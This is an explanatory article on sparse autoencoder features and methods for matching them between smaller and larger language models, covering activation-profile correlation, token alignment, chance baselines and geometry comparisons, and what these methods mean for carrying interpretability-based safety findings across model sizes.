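# Matching sparse autoencoder features between small and large language models, and what it means for carrying safety findings across

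## What is a sparse autoencoder feature, and why does its number mean nothing in another model?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a language model. This activity is a long list of numbers with no evident meaning, and the SAE rewrites it as a sum of a few parts chosen from many thousands. These parts are the SAE's features. Many of them respond to something a person can recognise, such as a language, a topic or a turn of phrase, and some respond to things that matter for safety, such as toxic speech. Every SAE belongs to one layer of one language model, and its features are numbered from zero up to tens of thousands or even millions. Feature matching means looking for a feature in one model that corresponds to a feature in another. Researchers usually do this because a small model takes fewer resources to study, and they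 would like to use what they learn from it on a larger one.

### From text to activation vectors

A language model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, a layer does not replace the vector it receives but adds to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of models, give the update at each layer as

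new vector = old vector + attention output + MLP output

The attention module brings in information from other tokens, and the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) transforms the information at the current token. After any layer, the token's vector equals its starting vector plus everything the layers so far have added. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Its value at one token and one layer is an activation vector.

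Single entries of an activation vector often respond to several unrelated things, so the vector is hard to interpret entry by entry. The working hypothesis behind SAEs is that a model represents concepts as directions in activation space, and that it uses many more directions than the vector has entries.

### Encoder, sparsity rule, decoder

An SAE looks for those directions. Let x be an activation vector with d entries, and let the SAE have n features, with n much larger than d. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, define one common type as follows (E and D stand for their encoder and decoder matrices, b for a learned offset):

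z = TopK(E(x − b))

x̂ = Dz + b

The encoder matrix E has one row per feature. The dot product of row i and the shifted vector gives a score for feature i. TopK keeps the k largest scores and sets the rest to zero, which gives the list of feature activations, z. The decoder matrix D has one column per feature, called the feature's decoder vector. The output x̂ is the offset plus at most k decoder vectors, each scaled by its feature's activation. Training adjusts E, D and b over a very large number of tokens to shrink the reconstruction loss ‖x − x̂‖², the squared distance between the original vector and the rebuilt one. The SAE's features are therefore whatever helps to rebuild x with at most k of them active at a time, rather than concepts that someone chose in advance.

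Google's public SAEs mostly use a different sparsity rule, JumpReLU. As McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, describe it, each feature has its own learned threshold: a score above the threshold passes unchanged, and a score below it becomes zero. Since this fixes no count in advance, the loss needs a second term to keep the count down:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₀

Here ‖z‖₀ is the number of non-zero activations and λ sets how heavily they weigh. (For most of their SAEs McDougall and colleagues penalise the distance from a target count instead.)

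The reconstruction is never exact, and the error can be large. Gao and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4, then ran GPT-4 with the reconstructed vectors in place of the original ones. Its predictions got worse, falling to the level expected of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. Findings about an SAE's features don't cover whatever the SAE leaves out, in either the small model or the large one.

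### How a feature gets its label

Right after training, a feature is a row of E, a column of D and a number. To find out what it responds to, researchers run a lot of text through the model, collect the passages on which the feature fires most strongly, and have a language model write a short description of what they have in common. Public directories such as Neuronpedia publish these descriptions for many features, and auditors often read only the descriptions.

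Such a label is a guess from a sample of inputs, and it can easily be too broad. Gao and colleagues mention a feature that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". An explanation that covered every "stop" still scored high, because the score depended mostly on catching the cases where the feature does fire, and false alarms lowered it little.

Labels can also overstate how widely a feature works. In *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, Karne (2026) tested features of Gemma-3-27B that fired on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase, and whose labels described content. These features failed to fire on the same sentence in Serbian up to four times as often as on an English rewording. The comparison somewhat favours English, since Karne chose the features partly because they fired on English. But that selection cannot explain a second difference, between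 Serbian's two alphabets, which convert into each other letter by letter. The features missed the Cyrillic version up to 1.35 times as often as the Latin one. The labels gave no indication of this gap. Since a label can be unreliable across alphabets within one model, we should not assume without testing that it holds in another model.

### Why the number is arbitrary

Suppose we swap features 7 and 4,211 in a trained SAE by exchanging their rows in E, their columns in D and any thresholds. For every input, the two activations also switch positions, but each still multiplies the same decoder vector, so the decoder's sum is unchanged.

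The general case follows directly from the formulas. Let P be a permutation matrix, which reorders the entries of a list. Replace E by PE and D by DPᵀ. TopK picks the largest scores wherever they stand, so reordering the scores merely reorders the output, and the new activations are Pz. The decoder then computes

DPᵀPz + b = Dz + b = x̂

because Pᵀ undoes P. The reconstruction is identical for every x, and so is its error. The sparsity penalty only counts non-zero entries, and their order makes no difference to a count. For a dictionary (the full set of features of one SAE) with 16,384 features, the number of possible orderings has about 62,000 digits, and the training loss is the same for all of them.

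So the loss cannot explain why a feature ended up in one position and not another. The starting values can. McDougall and colleagues fill the decoder with random numbers, copy them into the encoder, and give every feature the same threshold, so at the outset position 7 differs from position 4,211 only in its random draw. Each training step then applies the same rule at every position. Had the random draws come in another order, training on the same data would have produced the same features in that other order. The number records where training happened to put a feature, and nothing else. (Fresh random draws change more than the order. Two training runs on the same model also disagree about some of the features themselves.)

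*Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026) reports that feature 6159 in one of its SAEs responds to Chinese text. The release covers seven language models from Alibaba's Qwen family, with two SAEs for every layer, or 544 in total. Every one of these SAEs has a feature 6159, but there is no reason to expect that feature to respond to Chinese in any of the other 543.

The rule has two partial exceptions, both in Gemma Scope 2. McDougall and colleagues use Matryoshka training, in which the first stretch of the dictionary must reconstruct the activations reasonably well by itself, and so must progressively longer stretches. Swapping an early feature with a late one would therefore change the loss, so a feature with a low number is probably more general, but the number doesn't identify which feature it is. They also start training the SAEs for the instruction-tuned models (the versions trained to act as assistants)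 from the finished SAEs of the corresponding pretrained models, so a feature number has a good chance of keeping its meaning. That works because the two models have the same size and a common origin. An SAE for a 1-billion-parameter model can't be reused this way for a 27-billion-parameter one, because its weights don't fit the larger model's activation vectors.

### Why decoder vectors do not help directly

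Features also can't be matched between models of different sizes by pairing the decoder vectors that point the same way, because the vectors have different numbers of entries. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Lan, Torr and colleagues, 2024) compares Gemma-2-2B, whose activation vectors have 2,304 entries, with Gemma-2-9B, whose vectors have 3,584. The angle between a vector from one model and a vector from the other is undefined.

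Comparing decoder vectors directly across models would tell us very little, even when the vectors have the same number of entries. Four of the seven models in Qwen-Scope, from 1.7 billion to 35 billion parameters, have activation vectors of exactly 2,048 entries, so one could compute an angle between their decoder vectors. But Lan and colleagues point out that each model learns its own basis, the set of axes along which it lays out information. Entry 12 of one model's vector therefore doesn't correspond to entry 12 of another's, just as feature numbers don't correspond across models.

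Features from two models can be matched by using the same text for both. Lan and colleagues feed both models the same tokens, record when each feature fires, and pair features with similar records.

### What there is to carry over

A finding about a feature begins with a full address: language model, layer, SAE, number. The rest is a claim, and people who talk about transferring findings may have any of three claims in mind. One is a label, a statement of what the feature responds to. Another is that the feature works as a detector, so that its firing can flag inputs or internal states worth a closer look. The remaining one concerns an intervention: ablating the feature (removing its contribution from the activations) or steering with it changes the output in some particular way. The Qwen Team gives the usual formula for steering,

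h′ = h + αd

where h is the activation vector, d the feature's decoder vector and α the strength, negative if the aim is to suppress.

A Qwen3 model answering an English prompt switched to Chinese partway through. The Qwen Team ranked the features by how strongly they fired on the faulty answer and found feature 6159, the Chinese-language feature, high on the list. When they suppressed it during generation, the answer stayed in English. The label seems safe enough, and the intervention worked in the one example shown. That example doesn't establish whether the feature would be a good detector of unwanted language mixing, since it gives no error rate and a feature for Chinese presumably also fires when the user wants Chinese.

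These claims should be kept separate because each needs different evidence to carry over to a larger model. For a label, it may be enough to show that the counterpart fires on the same kinds of input. A detector also needs a new cut-off, because McDougall and colleagues note that the raw size of activations can vary by orders of magnitude between layers and sites of a single model, let alone between two models. Researchers then have to measure how often the new detector misses. For an intervention, matching inputs is the wrong evidence, because two features can fire on the same tokens even when the later layers of only one model use the signal.

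Barez and colleagues require a feature to both predict a concept and be causally relevant to it, and they warn that many of the units SAEs produce may have no causal role. Most SAE papers call any learned unit of a dictionary a feature, whether or not it has been tested. In this looser sense, "the same feature in both models" usually means only that the two units fire on the same inputs.

### What a transfer would save, and the public suites

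SAEs take more compute to train as language models grow. Gao and colleagues found that, with the number of active features held fixed, larger language models need larger SAEs to reach the same reconstruction error. Larger SAEs also need more training data. For GPT-4, the number of tokens to convergence grew roughly as n to the power 0.65, where n is the number of features. Doubling the number of features therefore takes about 1.6 times as many tokens, and because the encoder also doubles in size, its total work roughly triples. Gao and colleagues trained their largest SAE on 40 billion tokens. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), who built the first Gemma Scope suite at Google DeepMind, wrote that the cost of a comprehensive set of SAEs limits research outside industry, and McDougall and colleagues still call it costly compared with simpler tools such as probes (small classifiers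 trained on activations).

Labelling the features is also a lot of work. Gemma-3-27B has 62 layers, so even the narrowest available autoencoders, with 16,384 features per layer, yield about a million features to describe for the residual stream alone. When Karne collected labels for this model, Neuronpedia had them for four layers. Checking the labels adds more work. Gao and colleagues call it "extremely expensive" to use GPT-4 to measure how often a written explanation gives false positives.

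Matching saves less than these figures suggest, because both dictionaries must already exist. An auditor who first has to train the large model's SAE saves on labelling and on searching for relevant features, but must still do all of that training. Only a method that doesn't need a separate second dictionary could reduce it.

Google and the Qwen Team have each published trained SAEs for several model sizes within one family. These suites are the natural place to test whether features carry over between sizes, because researchers don't have to train the SAEs themselves.

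| Suite | Language models | Versions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2: 2B, 9B, selected layers of 27B | mostly pretrained |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3: 270M, 1B, 4B, 12B, 27B | pretrained and instruction-tuned |
| Qwen-Scope | Qwen3: 1.7B, 8B, 30B-A3B | pretrained |
| Qwen-Scope | Qwen3.5: 2B, 9B, 35B-A3B | pretrained |
| Qwen-Scope | Qwen3.5: 27B | instruction-tuned |

The Gemma 3 sizes come from Google's model card *gemma scope 2 4b it*. In the Qwen names, "A3B" marks a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 3 billion of its parameters on each token. Google DeepMind (2025) presents Gemma Scope 2 as a tool for safety work in particular, including studying jailbreaks and mismatches between a model's stated reasoning and its internal state.

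The two newer suites differ in ways that affect comparisons between model sizes. Gemma Scope 2 offers the same dictionary widths, from about 16,000 to about a million features, at every model size, so a researcher can hold the number of features constant while the model grows. In Qwen-Scope, the dictionaries of the ordinary (non-mixture) models grow with the model, at 16 features per entry of the activation vector, so the smallest model's dictionary has 32,000 features and Qwen3.5-27B's has 80,000. Qwen3.5-27B is also the only instruction-tuned model in the suite, so a feature found in Qwen3.5-9B but not in Qwen3.5-27B may be missing because of the instruction tuning rather than the size.

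## How are features matched by their activation profiles?

Matching starts with two trained dictionaries, one from each model, and a body of text. Researchers run the text through both models and record how strongly every feature fires on every token. A feature's activation profile is the resulting list of numbers, one per token, most of them zero. Entry 500 refers to the same place in the text in both models' profiles, so researchers can compare profiles across models, which they can't do with activation vectors. They then score every pair of profiles, give each feature a partner, discard unreliable pairs, and check that the remaining scores are better than chance.

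### The text

Lan and colleagues compared Gemma-2-2B with Gemma-2-9B on 22,500 tokens of web text, in 150 samples of 150 tokens. *Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2024) used a million tokens to compare Pythia-160M, a small transformer, with a model of similar size built on a different architecture, Mamba. The amount of text matters for rare features. A feature that fires once in 10,000 tokens would fire about twice in the shorter text, which is too few times to identify anything, and about 100 times in the longer one.

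A feature that never fires on the text has a profile of zeros, and its correlation with any other profile is undefined. The text therefore has to contain whatever the features of interest respond to. When Lan and colleagues repeated a comparison of two Pythia models using a different web corpus or more tokens, the overall similarity changed little. This suggests that the choice of text matters little for common features, but it is weak evidence about rarer ones, such as a feature for jailbreak attempts, which would seldom fire in either corpus.

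### Aligning the tokens

Models that share a tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) get the same tokens from the same text, so their profiles line up automatically. Lan and colleagues compared only such models. With different tokenizers, "1989" may be a single token for one model but two tokens, "198" and "9", for another.

Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, handle this by grouping each model's tokens into windows that cover the same text. Their algorithm starts each window with that model's next token. If the texts differ, it adds a token to the window with less text, and repeats until both windows decode to the same string. It then keeps only the activation at the last token of each window, when both models have read the whole string. In the example, the windows close at "1989", so the algorithm discards the activation on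 "198".

*SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) extended the algorithm to four models with different tokenizers. On educational web text, 93% of the windows closed after one token per model, and the aligned positions covered 91% to 93% of each model's tokens. Nine of about 11,500 text chunks failed to align fully, seven because of phrases in Khmer, Hebrew or Lao and two because of long strings of digits. The algorithm skips special tokens, such as the markers between turns of a chat, so a feature that fires only on those markers would have an empty profile, even if it strongly affects the model's behaviour.

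Another way to align the two models' tokens is by character position. *Ventriloquist LLMs* (2026) pairs each source token with the first target token that ends at the same character or later. This keeps every source token, but if the source model splits "1989" into "198" and "9" and the target model doesn't, both pieces are paired with "1989" and the target's activation counts twice. In the pairing with "198", the target model has also read the final "9", which the source model hasn't.

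### Choosing the layers

Each SAE belongs to one layer, so researchers have to decide which layers to compare. Wang and colleagues searched all 24 layers of Mamba for partners to features from Pythia's 12 layers. The partner of a feature in layer l usually turned up around layer 2l, which suggests starting from the same relative depth:

layer in large model ≈ layer in small model × (depth of large model ÷ depth of small model)

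Matching by relative depth pairs layer 14 of the 26 in Gemma-2-2B with layer 22 or 23 of the 42 in Gemma-2-9B. *Semantic Convergence* (Son, Rathore and colleagues, 2025) reports its best score for layer 14 with layer 19. The rule is good enough for choosing where to start, but it would be risky to conclude from a failed search of one layer that the larger model lacks the feature.

### Scoring a pair of features

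Let a and b be the profiles of two features over n aligned tokens, with averages ā and b̄. The usual score is the Pearson correlation:

r(a, b) = Σ(aₜ − ā)(bₜ − b̄) / √(Σ(aₜ − ā)² · Σ(bₜ − b̄)²)

It runs from −1 to 1, and it doesn't change if one feature's activations are all ten times larger, which is useful because activation sizes differ so much between models. Uncentred cosine leaves out the averages:

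c(a, b) = Σaₜbₜ / √(Σaₜ² · Σbₜ²)

Cosine similarity and correlation are nearly equal for features that fire on a small fraction of a long text, because both features' average activations are close to zero. The two scores can differ widely on short profiles with few zeros. For example, the profiles (4, 5, 4, 5) and (5, 4, 5, 4) have a cosine of 0.98 and a correlation of −1.

Another option is to ignore the sizes and look only at where each feature fires most strongly. If Tₖ(a) is the set of the k tokens with the highest activations, the overlap is

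Oₖ(a, b) = |Tₖ(a) ∩ Tₖ(b)| / k

Ognev and colleagues use k = 50. Two unrelated features would share k²/n of these tokens on average, or 0.025 tokens when n is 100,000, so even a small overlap is unlikely to be due to chance.

For feature i of one dictionary, the best-match score is the highest correlation with any feature j of the other:

sᵢ = maxⱼ r(aᵢ, bⱼ)

Two dictionaries of 16,384 features each give about 268 million pairs. That is manageable because a program can keep running totals of the activations, their squares and their products as it processes the text, without storing the profiles. With a million features in each dictionary, there would be about a trillion pairs, and researchers would first need to shortlist candidates.

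Here is a small example, with one feature from a small model and two candidates from a larger one.

| Token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small-model feature | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Large-model feature A | 0 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Large-model feature B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The averages are 1.25, 2.5 and 1. Putting them into the formula gives

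r(small, A) = 46 / √(25.5 × 84) = 0.99

r(small, B) = 30 / √(25.5 × 56) = 0.79

A is clearly the better match. Its activations are roughly double those of the small model's feature, but scale doesn't affect correlation, and its weak firing on token 4 barely lowers it. B's correlation is also fairly high, at 0.79, even though B fires on only one of the three relevant tokens. This is because token 5 has the largest activation, and B agrees with the small model's feature there. The cosine similarity of 0.81 is no more informative. Overlap of the top three tokens separates the candidates better, because A shares all three with the small model's feature and B shares one.

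If the small model's feature detected threats, B would miss two out of three. Anyone who carries over a detector should therefore report both the correlation and how often the partner fires when the original feature does.

Including the zeros in the calculation also matters. Suppose B had fired on tokens 2 and 5, and we had kept only the tokens on which both features fire. Two points always lie on a straight line, so the correlation would be exactly 1 or −1 (unless B's two values were equal), and the calculation would leave out token 8, which B missed. Ognev and colleagues keep the zeros because two features disagree when one fires and the other doesn't.

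Son and colleagues also tried cosine similarity and Euclidean distance on the Gemma 2 pair and found no significant change in their results. But those results were averages over whole dictionaries, and an individual feature could be matched to a different one without changing the averages much.

### Assigning partners

The best-match score picks a partner for each feature separately, so several features may end up with the same one. Whether to allow this is a real choice. Take two small-model features, p and q, and two large-model features, C and D, with these correlations:

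| | C | D |
|---|---|---|
| p | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| q | 0.88 | 0.20 |

Many-to-one matching gives C to both p and q. Mutual matching keeps a pair only if each feature is the other's best match, so it keeps p–C and leaves q unmatched. Greedy one-to-one matching takes the highest score in the table, p–C, removes both features, and repeats, so q has to pair with D at 0.20. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for assignment problems, finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total score. It chooses p–D and q–C, for a total of 1.73 against the greedy total of 1.10, but p is no longer paired with its best match, C.

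The best rule depends on the purpose. For an auditor who wants to find feature p's counterpart in the larger model, the plain best match, listed with its runners-up, is more suitable than one-to-one matching, which can assign p to D only because q also has to be matched. One-to-one matching is more useful for comparing whole dictionaries, where a few very general features could otherwise be matched to hundreds of others. It still needs a minimum score. Greedy matching as Son and colleagues define it continues until every feature in the smaller dictionary has a partner, however poor the match.

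*How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) compares SAEs from language models before and after some of the models' weights are deleted. It reports one-way, mutual and greedy match rates at five thresholds, and treats the mutual rate as the main result because it is the most conservative. Reporting several rates is useful because a large gap between the one-way and mutual rates shows that many features share the same best match.

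The matches also depend on the direction of the search, because, as Wang and colleagues point out, a best match is not always mutual. For example, C may be the best match for q while p is the best match for C. A search from the small model to the large one can show two small-model features sharing one large-model feature. To find a small-model feature that has turned into several narrower ones (splitting), researchers have to search from the large model to the small one. In the eight-token example, that reverse search might match B to the small-model feature, in which case B could be one of the narrower features it split into.

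### Why decoder weights work only within one activation space

Comparing decoder vectors can miss even a perfect correspondence between features because each model has its own axes, though it takes much less compute than comparing activations and needs no text. Suppose a second model's activation vectors were those of the first, all rotated in the same way, and the SAE's weights were rotated with them. Every feature would fire exactly as before, because rotation preserves dot products, so the correlation between each feature's activations in the two models would be 1. But for a random rotation in 2,048 dimensions, the cosine between a feature's old and new decoder vectors would typically have an absolute value of only about 0.02.

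SAE weights can be compared directly when the activations the SAEs were trained on share the same axes. The pruned models in *How Pruning Reshapes Features* keep the original model's axes. Lan and colleagues compared decoder vectors directly for two SAEs trained on one model. In *Mechanistic Permutability*, Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024) compared SAE weights across different layers of Gemma 2, which works because each layer adds to the residual stream without changing its axes. They reorder one dictionary to minimise the total squared distance between paired decoder and encoder weights, which is again an assignment problem.

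Differences in scale make features harder to match across layers. Activation vectors and JumpReLU thresholds grow from layer to layer, while decoder vectors stay about the same length. Balagansky and colleagues therefore multiply each decoder vector by its feature's threshold and divide the encoder weights by it, which leaves the SAE's output unchanged but makes the decoder vectors reflect the differences in scale. A language model that compared the features' descriptions rated the resulting matches as better than those made without rescaling, but it found almost no pairs with the same meaning in roughly the first ten layers.

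### Filtering the pairs

Most studies discard some feature pairs before reporting results. Ognev and colleagues require both features to fire at least ten times. Lan and colleagues drop pairs with a correlation below 0.1 and pairs whose features have no keyword in common among the five tokens that activate each most strongly. They also drop any feature whose top five tokens include a space, a line break, a punctuation mark or a padding token. As they explain, a feature that fires on the exclamation mark in "I am BOB!" may be responding to the name, so the token is a poor guide to what the feature represents.

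These filters raise the similarity scores considerably and typically keep only about a fifth of the pairs. That may be fine for a study of whether models share any features, but it is less acceptable in an audit, because models can gather information about a whole sentence at its final punctuation mark. An auditor would want to keep a feature that registers a harmful request at that point, but a keyword filter would remove it.

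A high minimum correlation has a similar side effect, because it selects for simple features. Wang and colleagues found that pairs with correlations near 1 were mostly features that respond to a single token, such as a suffix or a digit. Pairs for more complex ideas mostly scored between 0.3 and 0.8, because the two features responded to the same theme but activated most strongly on different examples. Lowering the minimum lets in more accidental matches.

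### How good a match chance alone produces

A small-model feature with no counterpart in the larger model will still have a best-match score above zero, because the score is the highest of 16,384 correlations and some of them will be positive by chance.

An idealised calculation shows how large this effect is. Treat every profile as a list of n independent, normally distributed numbers, unrelated to all the others. The correlation between two such profiles averages zero, with a standard deviation of about 1/√n. For m independent candidates, the highest of m standard normal draws grows roughly as √(2 ln m). At m = 16,384 that expression gives 4.4, and a more exact calculation gives 4.0. So

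best chance correlation ≈ 4/√n

Adding candidates raises this slowly. Wang and colleagues searched 24 dictionaries of 24,576 features, or 589,824 candidates, which raises the 4 to only 4.8. The number of inputs matters far more. For short profiles the approximation would exceed 1, so the first four rows below use the exact distribution of the correlation.

| Independent inputs | Best correlation by chance among 16,384 features |
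|---|---|
| 4 | above 0.999 |
| 6 | 0.99 |
| 8 | 0.96 |
| 12 | 0.89 |
| 50 | about 0.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.13 |
| 22,500 | 0.03 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.004 |

A best-match score of 0.5 is no evidence that two features are related when it comes from 50 prompts with one number per prompt. The same score over a million independent tokens would be overwhelming evidence that they are related, though not that they are the same.

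Real activations violate the assumptions, mostly in ways that push chance correlations above the values in the table. Sparsity is one cause. Suppose 2,000 features of the large model each fire on just one random token out of 22,500. A small-model feature that also fires once has about a 9% chance of sharing a token with at least one of them, and the correlation is then exactly 1, whereas the formula gives 0.03. Features with a few very large activations cause a similar problem, because one shared peak can dominate the sum. Matching therefore requires a minimum number of firings.

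The other problem is that neighbouring tokens are not independent. A feature for legal language may fire throughout a contract and nowhere else, so a whole document gives little more information than one observation. The 22,500 tokens in the Gemma comparison came from 150 samples. For features that follow the topic of a text, the effective sample size may be closer to 150 than to 22,500, and the chance level closer to 0.33 than to 0.03. A cut-off of 0.1 would then accept many accidental pairs.

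Nobody knows the right n in advance, so it is better to measure the chance level on the actual data. One way is to shuffle the order of the text samples in one model's records, using the same new order for all its features and keeping the tokens within each sample in place. Each feature keeps its firing rate, peaks and runs of consecutive firings, but its profile no longer lines up with the other model's profiles. The researcher then repeats the whole search, including taking the maximum and applying the filters. A match counts as better than chance if its score beats nearly all the shuffled scores of features that fire about as often.

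The baseline has to repeat the search, because the average correlation of randomly paired features is close to zero however short the text is, and a best-of-16,384 score will look high next to it even when every feature is noise. Lan and colleagues do use random pairs as their baseline, but they choose pairs by activation and then test whether the paired features' decoder vectors have a similar geometry, so the search doesn't directly inflate the score they are testing. Their p-values apply to the set of pairs as a whole and don't establish that any single pair is a real match.

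In another check, Ognev and colleagues skipped the SAEs and searched for the best correlation between each raw entry of one model's activation vectors and any entry in another model's, over 300,000 positions. The median best correlation was 0.14, where the idealised formula would give less than 0.01. Some of this may reflect real shared information rather than luck, but a score of 0.14 can arise without matching features.

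A shuffled null rules out coincidence, but even meaningless features might agree because they react to the same tokens in the text both models read. Researchers can test for this by replacing a learned component with a random one. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) replaces a trained SAE with random directions, using a threshold that keeps about as many features active per token (averages of 123 and 128). The trained features did better at matching symbols. The control is not quite fair, because the random dictionary had a median of only 50 active features and 11% of its features never fired.

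Lan and colleagues randomised the language model instead. They trained an SAE on a Pythia-70m whose weights, apart from the token embeddings, were random, and matched it with an SAE for the normal Pythia-70m. About 1% of the pairs survived the filters, compared with 2% to 4% when both language models were normal and the SAEs were trained on similarly little data. This difference is much smaller than the drop from the usual fifth, but it is the fairer comparison because the public SAEs were trained on far more data.

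### Profiles built from a few types of prompt

Safety researchers often want to study a particular behaviour without waiting for it to appear in web text. They can write prompts of several types, such as harmful requests, harmless requests, news reports about crime and violent fiction, and average each feature's activation over each type. This gives each feature a condition profile with one number per type. The method takes little compute, covers the relevant behaviour by design, and needs no token alignment because the averages are taken over whole prompts.

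Correlating average activations across four types of prompt is a very weak way to identify a feature's partner, because each profile contains only four numbers. Writing 200 prompts of each type makes those numbers more precise but doesn't add to them. In the idealised calculation, correlations between unrelated profiles of length four are spread evenly between −1 and 1, so 0.5% of candidates exceed 0.99. Among 16,384 features, about 82 would therefore look like near-perfect matches by chance. Testing a match by shuffling the four averages hardly helps. They have only 24 possible orders, so the p-value for a single pair can never fall below about 0.04, even before correcting for the search across candidates.

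Real features are likely to produce more false matches than random numbers do. If the harmful requests differ from the other prompts in several ways, such as mentioning weapons, asking for instructions and addressing the model directly, a feature that tracks any one of these differences will be high on the harmful requests and low on the rest. The condition profiles of these features will correlate at close to 1, although only one of the features may have anything to do with harm.

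*Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) uses a check that catches some of the bad candidates. The check identifies SAE features that are active in at least 80% of the contexts in a group, then measures how often they are active in random groups. One feature was active in 93.3% of its own group and 4.3% of the others. This test would exclude a feature that fires on nearly everything, but it would not exclude the weapons feature or the instructions feature, because both are specific to the harmful requests.

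To tell those apart, the researcher can keep one number per prompt instead of averaging. Four types with 50 prompts each give 200 entries, and the idealised chance level falls from nearly 1 to about 0.28. The differences between types would still dominate the correlation, so it helps to subtract each type's average first. The score then depends on whether two features activate more strongly on the same harmful requests. A feature for weapons and a feature for instructions should respond differently across a request for bomb-making instructions and a request for help with fraud. Candidates that pass can then be compared token by token on text that wasn't used to select them.

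## How well do features match between a smaller and a larger model?

In the middle layers of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, features matched by their activation profiles have an average correlation of about 0.6, and their decoder vectors are arranged similarly in the two models. Both results are well above chance. Neither shows what share of the smaller model's features have a counterpart in the larger one, or how closely the features an auditor would care about match.

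### How many pairs remain after filtering

Lan and colleagues list eight comparisons, but only two pair models of different sizes: Pythia-70M with Pythia-160M, and Gemma-2-2B with Gemma-2-9B. The rest compare models of equal size, such as Gemma-1-2B and Gemma-2-2B, or are controls. Son and colleagues later studied Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B in more detail. Both groups used public SAEs.

For the Pythia models, Lan and colleagues give the number of pairs left at two stages of filtering. Each dictionary has 32,768 features. These are four of the 55 layer pairs:

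| Layer of 70M | Layer of 160M | Pairs after token filters | Pairs after removing shared partners | Share of dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 23,600 | 7,553 | 23% |
| 3 | 1 | 26,578 | 5,853 | 18% |
| 3 | 5 | 8,170 | 4,796 | 15% |
| 5 | 3 | 6,625 | 1,880 | 6% |

The first row has the highest final share and the last row has the lowest. The average over all 55 layer pairs is 13%. Most of the loss in the second row comes from the rule against shared partners. More than 26,000 features passed the token filters, but most shared a best match with another feature.

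The true match rate could be higher or lower than the figures in the last column. It could be higher because the filters discard any feature that fires on punctuation, however good its partner, and because two narrow features in one model can both correspond to one broader feature in the other. It could be lower because a pair needs only a correlation of 0.1 and one shared keyword to pass, so two features with little else in common would count as a match.

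### Comparing the geometry of matched features

Correlation shows whether two features fire together. Lan and colleagues also asked whether matched features relate to one another similarly in both models, for example whether the features for "king" and "queen" are about as far apart in one model as in the other. If so, a suitable transformation might carry a direction from one model's activation space to the other's.

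For n matched pairs of features, let X be a matrix whose rows are the small model's decoder vectors, and Y a matrix whose rows are the larger model's matching decoder vectors, in the same order. X and Y can have different numbers of columns. Both measures that Lan and colleagues use allow for this, and neither changes if one of the spaces is rotated.

The first, singular value canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA), starts by reducing X and Y to the directions along which their rows vary most. It then looks for a direction a in the first space and a direction b in the second that make

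corr(Xa, Yb)

as large as possible. Xa holds one number per feature, its position along a, and Yb does the same for the partners. The procedure repeats this for further directions, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and the SVCCA score is the average of the correlations. A score of 1 means that, within the directions kept, a linear map turns one set of decoder vectors into the other exactly.

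Representational similarity analysis (RSA) doesn't fit a map. It computes the distance between every two features within each model,

Dᵢⱼ = ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖

and then takes the rank correlation between the two models' lists of distances. With 3,000 matched pairs, each list has about 4.5 million entries. RSA is stricter than SVCCA in one respect: stretching one space along some of its axes changes the distances, while SVCCA can undo the stretching.

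| Comparison | Difference in size | Pairs kept | SVCCA | RSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-1-2B and its instruction-tuned version, layer 12 (Lan and colleagues) | none | about 50% | 0.84 | 0.25 |
| Llama 3-8B-Instruct and Llama 3.1-8B, layer 25 (Lan and colleagues) | none | 7% | 0.30 | – |
| Gemma-2-2B layer 11 and Gemma-2-9B layer 21 (Lan and colleagues) | about 4× | typically 20% | 0.70 | 0.195 |
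| Gemma-2-2B layer 14 and Gemma-2-9B layer 19 (Son and colleagues) | about 4× | – | 0.73 | 0.22 |

The last row shows the highest scores that Son and colleagues found. Their other middle-layer pairs had SVCCA scores between 0.64 and 0.71. When they paired the same features at random, SVCCA averaged between 0.005 and 0.034, depending on the layers, so chance can't explain the similarity.

The RSA scores are also far above chance, but they are low. A rank correlation of 0.22 means that the order of distances in one model accounts for only about 5% of the variation in their order in the other. The low scores may reflect a limitation of RSA more than a difference between the models. *ScopeSAE* (Zeng, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports an average absolute cosine of about 0.02 between decoder vectors in several SAEs for Llama-3.2-1B, which is close to the value for random directions. If the Gemma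 dictionaries are similar and their decoder vectors have length 1, most distances are close to 1.41, and small disturbances can reorder them.

The table also shows that model size isn't the only thing that affects the score. The two Llama models have the same number of parameters as each other but score much lower than the two Gemma 2 models. Their SAEs use different sparsity rules and dictionary sizes, only one of the models is instruction-tuned, and layer 25 is late in a 32-layer model. Any of these could lower the score. None of the comparisons varies only model size.

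### The control with a randomised model

Similar geometry could come from the text rather than the models, and the randomised Pythia-70M that Lan and colleagues used as a control also tests this. An SAE trained on the randomised model explained 71% of the variance in its activations on average, nearly as much as the 75% for an SAE trained the same way on the normal model. But the two SAEs' features had very low SVCCA and RSA scores, even at the same layer.

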